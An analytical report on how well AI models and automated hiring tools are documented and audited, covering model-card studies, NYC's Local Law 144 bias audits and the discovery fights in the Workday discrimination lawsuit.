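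A model's popularity, measured by downloads, explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in how much its card covered, whereas who developed it mattered a great deal. Users evidently are not pushing developers to document their models better, or are not succeeding.

A much larger study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), used software to read the documentation of 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The software turns whatever a developer has published into a standard inventory, so missing items show up as empty fields.

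| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Any description | 99.99% |
| A meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risks | 10% |
| Intended use, ethical considerations, evaluation metrics | 0% |

The zeros are hard to believe, because *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 Hugging Face cards and found evaluation metrics in more than 90 of them. The tool probably missed some information, which Erfan and colleagues acknowledge is possible, so the figure for meaningful descriptions may also be too low. The two studies agree on the general pattern. In the smaller one too, nearly all developers described the technical features of their models, but several categories that matter for transparency appeared in fewer than half of the cards.

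Comparisons within the large study are more reliable than its totals, because the tool processed every model's documentation in the same way. Developers who document one thing well tend to document others. The tool found documented technical limitations for 49 per cent of models that came with both a research paper and a list of datasets, but for only 7 per cent of models that came with neither.

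The large companies are also secretive about their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

| What the index measured | Result |
|---|---|
| How developers acquired their training data | 31% of possible points |
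| Size, makeup and availability of the training data | 15% of possible points |
| Evaluated risks before release and published the results at release | 4 of 13 companies |
| Published enough for outsiders to reproduce the risk evaluation | 1 of 13 companies |
| Published a log of changes to the model | 13 of 13 companies |

The change logs are useful to auditors who need a version history, although six of the 13 companies did not explain how they number and retire versions. The results on training data are worse than the percentages suggest, because the index covers the languages and subjects in the data but not demographic groups. An auditor could not tell even from IBM's full marks how the data represent women or older workers.

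The average score fell from 58 in 2024, but the index team made its criteria stricter in 2025 and kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* takes this change into account when reporting the fall. The drop in participation is a clearer sign of declining openness. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30 per cent of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent the year before. The scores are for models that were current in May 2025 and are now old.

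Models with published weights can still be poorly documented. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released a national model along with its data and training code, which shows that fuller disclosure is possible.

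None of these studies examined hiring products. The closest evidence is the 2019 survey by Raghavan and colleagues, in which 13 of 18 vendors published nothing about validation. A vendor that builds a CV ranker on another company's model depends on that company's documentation. If that company never disclosed where the training data came from, the vendor cannot tell an employer.

### When complete documents are uninformative or wrong

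Fuller documentation might not help much, because a developer can fill in every section and reveal nothing. Almost all the models in the large Hugging Face study had a description, but hardly any of the descriptions had useful content. The transparency index has a similar weakness, since on some indicators it gives companies a point for stating that they lack the information and naming whoever has it. That answer is honest and worth having, but it raises a company's score without giving an auditor the missing information.

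Documents can also be selective or false. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites interviews with developers who chose which ethical issues to write about. According to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021), the researchers who proposed model cards recognised that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its writer. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains.

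Language models can now draft the documentation, which will probably make complete documents more common but not more accurate. From the start, Gebru and colleagues opposed automating this work because they wanted the questions to make people think about their data while they could still change it. A developer who has to write down that the training data contain few women over 50 may collect more data about them, but won't have that prompt if a program fills in the form afterwards.

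An honest and complete card can mislead too, if its author tested the wrong thing. The US health-risk score predicted the cost of care as a stand-in for illness. A card that compared predicted with actual costs could have accurately reported good results for both Black and white patients. It would still have been useful, because it would have named cost as the target, and an auditor needed that fact to reach a different conclusion.

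The objection is therefore weaker against specific statements, which an auditor can check, than against vague ones. A warning that a model "may reflect social biases" is compatible with any result. Suppose instead that a vendor reports in its model card that version 3.1 passed 50 per cent of 2,000 men and 46 per cent of 2,000 women at a threshold of 70, a ratio of 0.92. In the employer's log, the same version passed 190 of 500 women, or 38 per cent, at the same threshold. The difference between the two rates for women is about 3.2 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

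The vendor may have misreported its test, or the women who applied to this employer may differ from those in the vendor's sample. The auditor can find out which by asking for the vendor's test data and running version 3.1 on it again. If the result is 46 per cent, the card was accurate and the difference comes from the applicants. If the vendor has deleted the data, the auditor can still report the 38 per cent but cannot tell whether the card was accurate.

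## What New York City's mandatory bias audits reveal

In July 2023, New York City began enforcing the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The law gives employers less choice about what to disclose than vendors have when they write model cards. It specifies what the audits must calculate but does not set a standard for an acceptable result. Researchers have since collected more than a hundred of the published audits.

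### Which tools the law covers

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) forbids employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The law covers tools that produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, and "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. It applies to screening as well as the final choice, so it could cover the sales manager software.

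The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined "substantially assist or replace" narrowly. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's judgement. If two employers license the same ranking software, one that interviews the 20 highest scorers needs an audit, but one that tells recruiters to give the score and work experience equal weight doesn't.

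The rule also covers a tool only if a computer chose at least some of its inputs and their weights. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues note in *Auditing Work* (2024) that this excludes even a tool whose weights someone set by hand in order to discriminate. The city's published answers to common questions, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), exclude software that searches for people who have not applied for the job. Searches like Barcelona Activa's would therefore probably need no audit.

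The auditor must not have helped to build or use the tool, and must not work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city does not approve auditors. The employer or the vendor hires the auditor, so these "independent" audits are commissioned. A vendor may arrange one audit for all its clients, but each employer remains responsible for having one.

Employers must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The hospital group NYU Langone objected in a comment on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* that this wait would delay hiring. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year. The final rule lets an employer post one general notice on its website, which avoids the delay but makes the notice easier to miss. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process,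 but the employer does not have to offer one.

### What the auditor calculates

The auditor compares men with women, racial and ethnic groups with one another, and combinations of sex and race. The rule takes its categories from the federal EEO-1 report, which the EEOC plans to end, so the city may eventually need its own list.

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the usual selection rates and impact ratios. For a tool that only gives scores, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and uses the share of each group above it, called the scoring rate:

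$$r_g = \frac{\text{share of group } g \text{ scoring above the overall median}}{\text{highest such share in any group}}$$

This measure's weakness is that few employers interview everyone who scores above the median. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, their scores follow bell curves with the same spread, and the men's average is a quarter of a standard deviation higher.

| Who gets an interview | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
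|---|---|---|---|
| Top half of all applicants | 55.0% | 45.0% | 0.82 |
| Top fifth | 23.5% | 16.5% | 0.70 |
| Top tenth | 12.2% | 7.8% | 0.64 |

The published ratio would be 0.82 whichever threshold the employer used. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends that auditors also report disparities at other points in the score range.

The rule requires no test of statistical significance, which matters because one applicant can change the ratios substantially when a group is small. In one of the city's own examples, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The ratio for Asian women is 0.33, because three out of 12 score above the median, compared with 12 out of 16 Hispanic men. Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men also score above it. If the fourth had too, that group's rate would have been 100 per cent, and the ratio for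 Hispanic men would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.75.

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, if the summary still gives the group's size and rate. A percentage is a poor way to identify small samples. The four men in the example make up 2.4 per cent of the applicants, so the auditor must include their ratio. In a pool of 500,000 applicants, the auditor could leave out the ratio for a group of 9,000, which is large enough to measure precisely.

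The employer must post a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the date it began using the tool, and the source of the data. For each group, the summary must give the number of applicants, the rate and the ratio. It must also give the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.

The required calculations do not cover age, disability, or whether the scores predict job performance. A 50-year-old applicant could look up how women fared but not how older people did. The law also sets no pass mark, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says it does not require employers to act when an audit suggests a disparate impact, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

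### Why a missing audit proves little

In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as job seekers might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Wright, Muenster and colleagues report in *Null Compliance* (2024) that 18 of the employers had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had posted a report.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer for which no report was found might not use such a tool, might not have heard of the law, or might have decided that its tool is not covered. It might also be waiting for an auditor, or have kept its audit private or posted it where nobody can find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Although outsiders can count the employers that comply, they can't tell how many others are breaking the law.

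The researchers surveyed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that completed the survey said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Through the replies, the researchers also found two audit reports that the students had missed. Groves and colleagues conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the law's definition of these tools until most companies considered theirs exempt. Some members of the team belong to organisations that submitted comments on the rule, so they were not neutral observers of the lobbying.

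The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire graduates of Cornell University, so the results may not hold for shops or warehouses.

Several employers had posted the same report as their vendor, which left 13 different reports. Of the 386 impact ratios in them, nine were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues also say that 96 per cent of reports were above 0.8, but this must be a share of individual ratios, because no whole number of reports out of 13 or 18 comes to 96 per cent. Even as a share of ratios, it doesn't quite match the count of nine, which would make it nearly 98 per cent.

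The published ratios may look better than those of hiring tools in general. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several said clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report showing ratios below 0.8. The auditors sell these services, and nobody outside can check their accounts, but the accounts fit the pattern in the published figures.

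### What 116 audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, a team from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several universities, gathered every audit they could find between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each of one tool for one kind of job. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. The team found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. More than 98 per cent of those companies use software to manage applications, but the law does not cover all such software.

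Audits also did not always stay online. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved a copy. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of those successors appeared to reuse data from the same period as the earlier report, so an annual audit may not cover a new year of decisions.

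Many audits lacked basic facts. In 86 per cent of them, the team could not find the date when the employer began using the tool, although the law requires it, and in 62 per cent they could not identify the job. Without a version number, they could not tell whether changes in the ratios from one year to the next came from the software or the applicants.

About 75 per cent of the reports used records of real decisions, 16 per cent used test data, and 9 per cent did not say clearly which they used. Test data can be very poor evidence. One audit used scores from a random-number function, which gives every group roughly the same results no matter how the tool behaves. In another, every group had exactly the same selection rate. A careful paired test could also count as test data. DCWP has set no requirements for such data, to leave room for good practice to develop. It lets employers use test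 data when they have too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, a term it does not define. Employers that do not ask applicants their race or sex can use the same exception.

Auditors sometimes cannot get better data. In interviews with 16 auditors and other specialists in 2023, Groves and colleagues found that auditors faced "enormous practical and cultural challenges" in getting data from employers and vendors. The law places its duties on the employer and gives the auditor no right to see the scores, which the vendor often holds. The sample included only people who agreed to take part. The interviews took place during the law's first six months, so access may have improved since.

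Even an audit that uses real decisions may take them from other employers. The rule lets several employers pool their records, and DCWP does not require them to be hiring for the same kind of job. An employer must contribute any records it has, but one that has never used the tool may rely entirely on other companies' data. Pooling across jobs hid most of the adverse impact in the pymetrics records, and these audits can pool across employers as well.

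Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in audits of HireVue products that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted separately. Shared data could explain the match, so someone applying to JetBlue cannot tell how much of the audit JetBlue posted describes its own decisions.

Fifty-four per cent of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible when every group is compared with the most selected one. Most of these audits came from one firm, DCI Consulting Group, whose way of combining data sometimes produced a different comparison group. Another auditor ignored groups below 2 per cent of the data when choosing the comparison group. Either choice raises the ratios for all the other groups, so a ratio of 0.85 in one audit may reflect a larger disparity than 0.80 in another.

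### How many ratios fell below four-fifths

In the larger collection, 53 per cent of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues counted individual ratios rather than audits, and found that nine out of 386, or 2.3 per cent, were below 0.8. The two figures differ partly because a full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combinations. If 2.3 per cent of ratios are below 0.8 and they are scattered at random, about 41 per cent of full audits will contain at least one. The remaining difference could come from the larger and later sample.

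All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparing men with women. Gerchick and colleagues also counted each kind of comparison within an audit separately, and 23 per cent of these sets of results had a ratio below 0.8. In 41 per cent of those cases, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of a white group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

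Small groups probably account for some of the low ratios. In the city's example of a selection tool, one ratio is below 0.8, at 0.789 for Native American women. The tool selected seven of the 17, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The 53 per cent figure therefore does not measure the share of tools that discriminate. It could be too high because of chance, or too low because of pooling, random test data and unpublished audits.

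Some auditors and vendors still drew firm conclusions. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but did not publish the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when race or sex was missing for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

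### Applicants whose race or sex is unknown

In 83 per cent of the audits, race or sex was missing for at least some applicants, and in several it was missing for a large majority. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the applicants with missing data could change the results.

Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 225 of 500 Black applicants, and another 300 applicants do not state their race. The published ratio is 0.90. The team's main calculation assumes that all 300 belong to the group in question and that the tool rejected them all, while the other group's selection rate stays the same. A milder version divides the 300 in the same proportions as the known applicants, so that 100 are Black, but still assumes that the tool rejected all 100:

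$$\frac{225/(500+300)}{0.50} \approx 0.56 \qquad\qquad \frac{225/(500+100)}{0.50} = 0.75$$

Under the first assumption, the lowest possible value is below 0.8 for 70 per cent of the impact ratios in the published audits. Under the milder assumption, the share is 28 per cent. These figures show that many of the reassuring ratios could be below 0.8 if the missing data followed an unfavourable but possible pattern. They do not estimate how many ratios are really below 0.8, since a tool is unlikely to reject every member of a group who leaves a question blank.

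The employer could narrow the range by publishing how many of the unidentified applicants the tool selected, but the rule does not require this. The city also forbids auditors to infer applicants' missing race data from their names and addresses. This avoids the errors of such methods, but auditors can then use only other employers' records or test data instead.

### One problem or seventeen

An employer that breaks the law faces a fine of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use is a separate violation. At the top rate, the fines for using one unaudited tool would come to about $547,500 a year. The city has relied on complaints to enforce the law, but applicants who do not know that software scored their applications are unlikely to complain.

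In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 up to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective". When the state's auditors phoned the city's helpline posing as complainants, 75 per cent of their calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

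DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality, auditor independence and the data used. DLA Piper adds that DCWP had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The true number of violations could be much higher, because the 32 companies came from lists of employers with published audits compiled by researchers at Cornell and the ACLU. Checking those companies could uncover faulty audits, but not employers that had failed to publish a required audit.

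DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to improve its handling of complaints, consult technical experts and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It refused to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations that doesn't depend on complaints, or to fully investigate all the potential violations the state had identified. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, which conducts many of these audits and stands to gain from stricter enforcement.

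Wright and colleagues say that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it does. The law lets the city go to court to correct violations and doesn't require a complaint first. It doesn't mention a power to demand employers' records, which DCWP would need to find out how much weight recruiters give a score.

The audit requirements have not changed much since. In August 2026 the city's web page on the law, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, showed no new rule and still carried a notice that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees but does not change the audit requirements. Enforcement may become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has more money and staff, and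 a commissioner who favours a more aggressive approach across all its work.

### The case for the law

In the law's favor, almost none of this information was public before. Gerchick and colleagues could calculate the effect of missing data because the final rule made employers publish the number of applicants whose race or sex was unknown. The city added that requirement after public comments on an earlier draft. The Comptroller could find faults in the audits because employers had to post them. Even a weak audit gives regulators and applicants' lawyers a document to question.

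Some of the law's benefits may occur inside companies. Wright and colleagues, who are among its main critics, think it is most likely to work by making employers measure what their tools do and ask whether they need them. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers have avoided the tools even without enforcement. If those employers were using biased software, applicants may be better off.

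The law requires no impact ratios for human screening, so an applicant who learns that a tool has a ratio of 0.85 cannot tell whether a recruiter would have been fairer. One commenter on the rule argued that a recruiter who glances at a CV for ten seconds is also biased, and that nobody can audit the decision because nobody records the reasons. The field experiments on employers support the claim of bias. Employers could calculate selection rates for human decisions too, and Wright and colleagues recommend requiring them to do so.

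The lack of a pass mark is also defensible, because with groups as small as those in the city's examples, a strict minimum ratio of 0.8 would penalise some employers for chance results. Wright and colleagues would still prefer a minimum, even an arbitrary one, because employers must now publish figures that could be used against them in court but get no legal protection in return.

Many of the other faults would be easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers file each audit with the city, in a standard format with a version number, before using the tool. Under their proposal, the city would keep every audit online. Wright and colleagues would also extend the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, whatever weight the employer says it gives the result. An outsider who knew that an employer used such a tool could then treat a missing audit as a violation.

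## Why vendors and employers withhold evidence, and how it can be obtained

New York's law makes employers publish totals, but it does not give outsiders the applications, scores or model behind them. Companies that refuse to release those usually cite trade secrets, applicants' privacy, security or their contracts. Another reason, which they seldom mention in public, is that a plaintiff could use a recorded disparity in court.

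### How strong the reasons are

A trade secret is information that has value because competitors do not have it. A vendor's weights and source code can qualify, since a rival could copy them. A count of how many men and women passed a screening cannot help anyone build a ranking model. The outputs for thousands of test applications fall in between, because a competitor could train an imitation on them. Courts handle such material through protective orders, which limit who may see it and what they may do with it. Trade secrecy therefore rarely justifies refusing all examination of a model, though it does justify restricting who examines it.

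Application files contain addresses, work histories and sometimes health information, so privacy is a serious concern. Removing names is not always enough, because a list of past employers with dates can identify someone. But an auditor measuring selection rates needs only totals, and one who needs individual records can work on the company's own computers, as the Northeastern University team did at pymetrics. Privacy also cannot justify refusing to show applicants their own files.

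The security argument for withholding evidence is that people who know a system's rules will game them. An applicant can add the keywords a ranker rewards. For a similar reason, the IRS does not disclose how it selects tax returns for audit. How much this matters depends on what the bias auditor would reveal. Disclosing that a model deducts points for being over 50 would not help applicants game it, because they cannot change their age. A retired model is also much less sensitive than the current one.

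Employers have more reason to fear litigation than its absence from public statements suggests, because they may be sued whether they ignore a disparity or act on it. New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. The ruling left employers free to design a fairer test before anyone takes it, which gives vendors a reason to look for disparities early, but it does not reduce the legal risk they face from the results of later bias tests.

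An applicant who has lost a job to a biased system needs the very records that the company fears. A lawsuit against Workday shows how customer contracts and fear of litigation can keep applicants from getting them.

### The claims against Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. In February 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in federal court. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, describes the case. Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and that all of them rejected him, some within hours. His CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have indicated his race. They also allege that Workday trains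 its AI on information about employers' existing staff and so reproduces past bias, which Workday disputes.

None of these facts about Mobley's own applications would prove discrimination. A rejection within hours suggests that a computer made the decision, but it could have used a simple filter, such as one that rejects anyone without a required licence. A language model might also infer the applicant's race from Morehouse and favour the applicant, as the models in Karvonen and Marks's experiment did.

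The number of rejections is weak evidence too. According to the plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same independent chance, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. Real chances vary between people, which makes long runs of rejections more common. The case therefore needs evidence about how the software treated groups.

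Mobley sued the vendor, Workday, whereas most hiring cases target the employer. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the disparate-impact claims proceed but rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate. She reasoned that, on Mobley's account, employers had handed part of their traditional hiring role to Workday's software, which recommended some candidates and rejected others. The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), although the agency had not itself sued an employer over AI.

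### Preliminary certification in 2025

The age claim is a collective action, which people must choose to join. On 16 May 2025, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the plaintiffs to notify potential members (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). The proposed collective consisted of people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and had been "denied employment recommendations".

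At this stage, the plaintiffs needed substantial allegations that the members had a claim in common, but they did not have to prove a disparity. Judge Lin found that they met this standard because all the members had allegedly faced the same AI recommendation system. She thought the main question, whether that system had a disparate impact on people over 40, could be answered for everyone together even if employers gave the recommendations different weight.

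Workday objected that its software did not recommend anyone. Judge Lin compared this with the company's own description of Candidate Skills Match, a feature that extracts skills from a job advertisement and an application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She wrote that Workday had not explained why that was not a recommendation or assessment. But customers can turn the feature off, and it can return "pending" or "unable to score", so someone who applied through Workday may never have received a score.

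The parties also argued about another tool, Workday Assessment Connector. The complaint links it to pymetrics, while Workday said the tool only connects employers to other companies' AI. Bommasani and colleagues found adverse impact in pymetrics records, but that finding concerns pymetrics' own models and is not evidence about Candidate Skills Match.

Workday wanted the judge to require more proof because the parties had already exchanged some evidence. She refused, partly because such a rule would reward a party for withholding important evidence until after the decision. She left the closer examination for later, when Workday could ask her to decertify the collective (break it up into individual cases).

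### The 2026 rulings

The plaintiffs won most of the disputes about whether the law covers their claims, but they lost the main one about evidence.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 6 March 2026 | Job applicants may bring disparate-impact claims over age |
| 29 May 2026 | Workday may withhold its bias tests and need not produce its customers' applicant data |
| 22 June 2026 | Claims under California law and a claim about proxies for disability may proceed |
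| 24 June 2026 | Judge Lin leaves the ruling on bias tests in place |

HR Dive (2026) reports that the March ruling differs from decisions by two federal appeals courts, which had held that the age discrimination law does not protect applicants in this way. In the same ruling, Judge Lin dismissed a disability claim by a cancer survivor with asthma because the plaintiffs had not described how Workday's products discriminated. They later alleged that the software used signals such as employment gaps and medical leave, which often go with ill health.

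That was enough for the judge in June, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report. She also held that California's discrimination law could cover people who live and apply for jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. The disability claim shows that plaintiffs suing over software must plausibly explain how it discriminates before they have the right to inspect it.

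### Who has to hand over the records

During discovery, a stage of a US lawsuit, each side can demand evidence from the other. This lets plaintiffs see material that companies would not publish, but those suing Workday had trouble getting its own bias tests and the records of its customers' applicants.

Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, covered Workday's bias tests. Favro explains in *AI Governance* that she did so even though she accepted that the tests had "probative value". Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, and only people who needed the tests for that purpose had access to them. Producing the data might have revealed how the lawyers thought about the case.

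Judge Beeler was not persuaded by the plaintiffs' objections to Workday's claim of privilege. The plaintiffs mainly argued that privilege protects communications, not facts, and that data scientists had written the testing code. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, they also argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", failing to keep audit data from 2023 and 2024, and showing some results to an outside auditor.

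Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, calls the decision a roadmap. The firm advises companies to have lawyers choose the data and methods from the start, and to keep that work separate from tests run to comply with regulations. It also warns that a company that relies on favourable results in court risks losing the privilege. Workday can therefore say publicly, as it did in June, that it rigorously tests its products and that they do not harm protected groups, but the plaintiffs cannot check those tests.

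A fair argument for the privilege is that some vendors would stop testing if plaintiffs could obtain every internal test, and nobody would find or fix the disparities. But the privilege is hard to defend when a vendor uses the same tests to reassure customers. A reasonable compromise would let vendors keep exploratory tests confidential but require them to run a separate, standard test and disclose the results.

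Workday's software handles the applicant records, but its contracts give ownership of the content to the customer, meaning the employer (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The contracts allow disclosure when the law requires it, and the plaintiffs argued that a court order would meet that condition. Judge Beeler held that Workday still did not control the data, because it had no right to obtain them on demand. Customers could go to court to stop the disclosure.

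Workday had pointed to the employers, so the plaintiffs had to ask them for the data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* reports that some of the companies the plaintiffs subpoenaed told them to get it from Workday. The judge encouraged the parties to reach an agreement. The plaintiffs needed records from both Workday and the employers, because neither a vendor's scores nor an employer's decisions alone can show whether the software caused a gap in outcomes.

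Contract wording causes this problem, so different wording could prevent it. Favro advises companies to use data-sharing agreements to limit what they can be made to hand over. An employer could instead insist on a clause requiring the vendor to keep the scores and release them to an auditor, and the vendor could ask the employer to supply outcomes. But few employers have much reason to insist if the audit could hurt them.

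The plaintiffs did get Workday's own EEO-1 reports and its records for the federal office that oversees government contractors. Judge Beeler considered these relevant because Workday uses the same AI tools on its own applicants. The EEO-1 reports are a poor substitute for applicant records, though, because they don't include selection rates or ages.

The plaintiffs' lawyers share the blame for the slow progress. Judge Lin wrote that they appeared to have done little for months, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026). Workday had given them a customer list on 7 October 2025, but by mid-January they had not subpoenaed any employers. They had apparently left whole volumes of documents unopened. As early as June 2025, Workday had suggested getting applicant data from the employers,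 according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Andy Scroggins Discusses Workday Dispute Signaling Shift in AI Bias Litigation* (2025).

### The November 2026 motions

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to certify the case as a class action, which would cover people without requiring them to sign up. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked her to decertify the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the two filings. The arguments below are Workday's, and the court has not ruled on them.

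Workday argues that it is a software vendor and made none of the hiring decisions. The plaintiffs challenge Candidate Skills Match and two newer features. Spotlight measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday says two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on and how to configure them. On this view, the court would have to examine the decisions job by job.

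Earlier in the case, the plaintiffs argued that Workday's AI affected everyone it scored, whatever each employer did next. The judge's reasoning in 2025 helped them, but they now need evidence to support that argument. For example, if an employer used only Fetch, people who applied for an advertised job may have had no contact with the challenged software.

Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the collective action. That lack of evidence could defeat many individual claims. But applicants do not normally see their scores or know which features an employer has switched on, so they need Workday's or the employers' records to prove that the AI assessed them.

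According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data from discovery contain no ages, and would not give an opinion on causation. That leaves the main question in the age case unanswered. The plaintiffs have to prove a disparity, so the missing data hurt them more than Workday, but the gap is not evidence that the software treats older people equally.

An expert might estimate ages from graduation dates if the data include them. Errors in these estimates would make a disparity look smaller. Suppose there are equal numbers of older and younger applicants, the software passes 40 per cent of the older group and 50 per cent of the younger, and the expert misclassifies a random 10 per cent of each group. The measured rates would be 41 and 49 per cent, so a gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 8.

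Workday also cites the plaintiffs' declarations as a sign that the challenged features made no difference. The plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak because people join such a case after employers reject them, so their declarations would contain mostly rejections whether or not the software was fair.

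Complete records from the same employers would allow a much better test. Suppose the impact ratio for older applicants fell from 0.90 to 0.70 at employers that switched on a feature, but only from 0.90 to 0.88 over the same period at employers that never used it. The difference would suggest that the feature, or something else those employers changed at the same time, caused the larger drop. An expert would need dates, settings, ages and outcomes from both groups of employers to make this comparison.

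Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she decertifies the collective, its members will have to pursue their age discrimination claims individually, and few could afford to hire a statistician.

### Other ways to get evidence

The plaintiffs did not even get a list of Workday's customers until more than two and a half years after Mobley sued. Other routes may be faster, but most give fewer people access or provide less material.

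| Route | Who can use it | What it can produce | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Plaintiffs whose claims survive dismissal | Records, documents, testimony and sometimes models | Privilege, cost and split control |
| Regulator's demand | A public authority with legal powers | Documents, data and, under some laws, code | The authority has to choose to act |
| Request for one's own data | The person concerned | That person's file and an explanation of the decision | No comparison with other applicants |
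| Public-records request | Usually anyone | Contracts, manuals and sometimes model files | Covers public bodies, with many exemptions |
| Research agreement | Researchers the company accepts | Detailed records and help running models | The company can refuse |
| Researcher access under EU platform law | Approved researchers | Internal data from the largest online platforms | Does not cover most hiring software |

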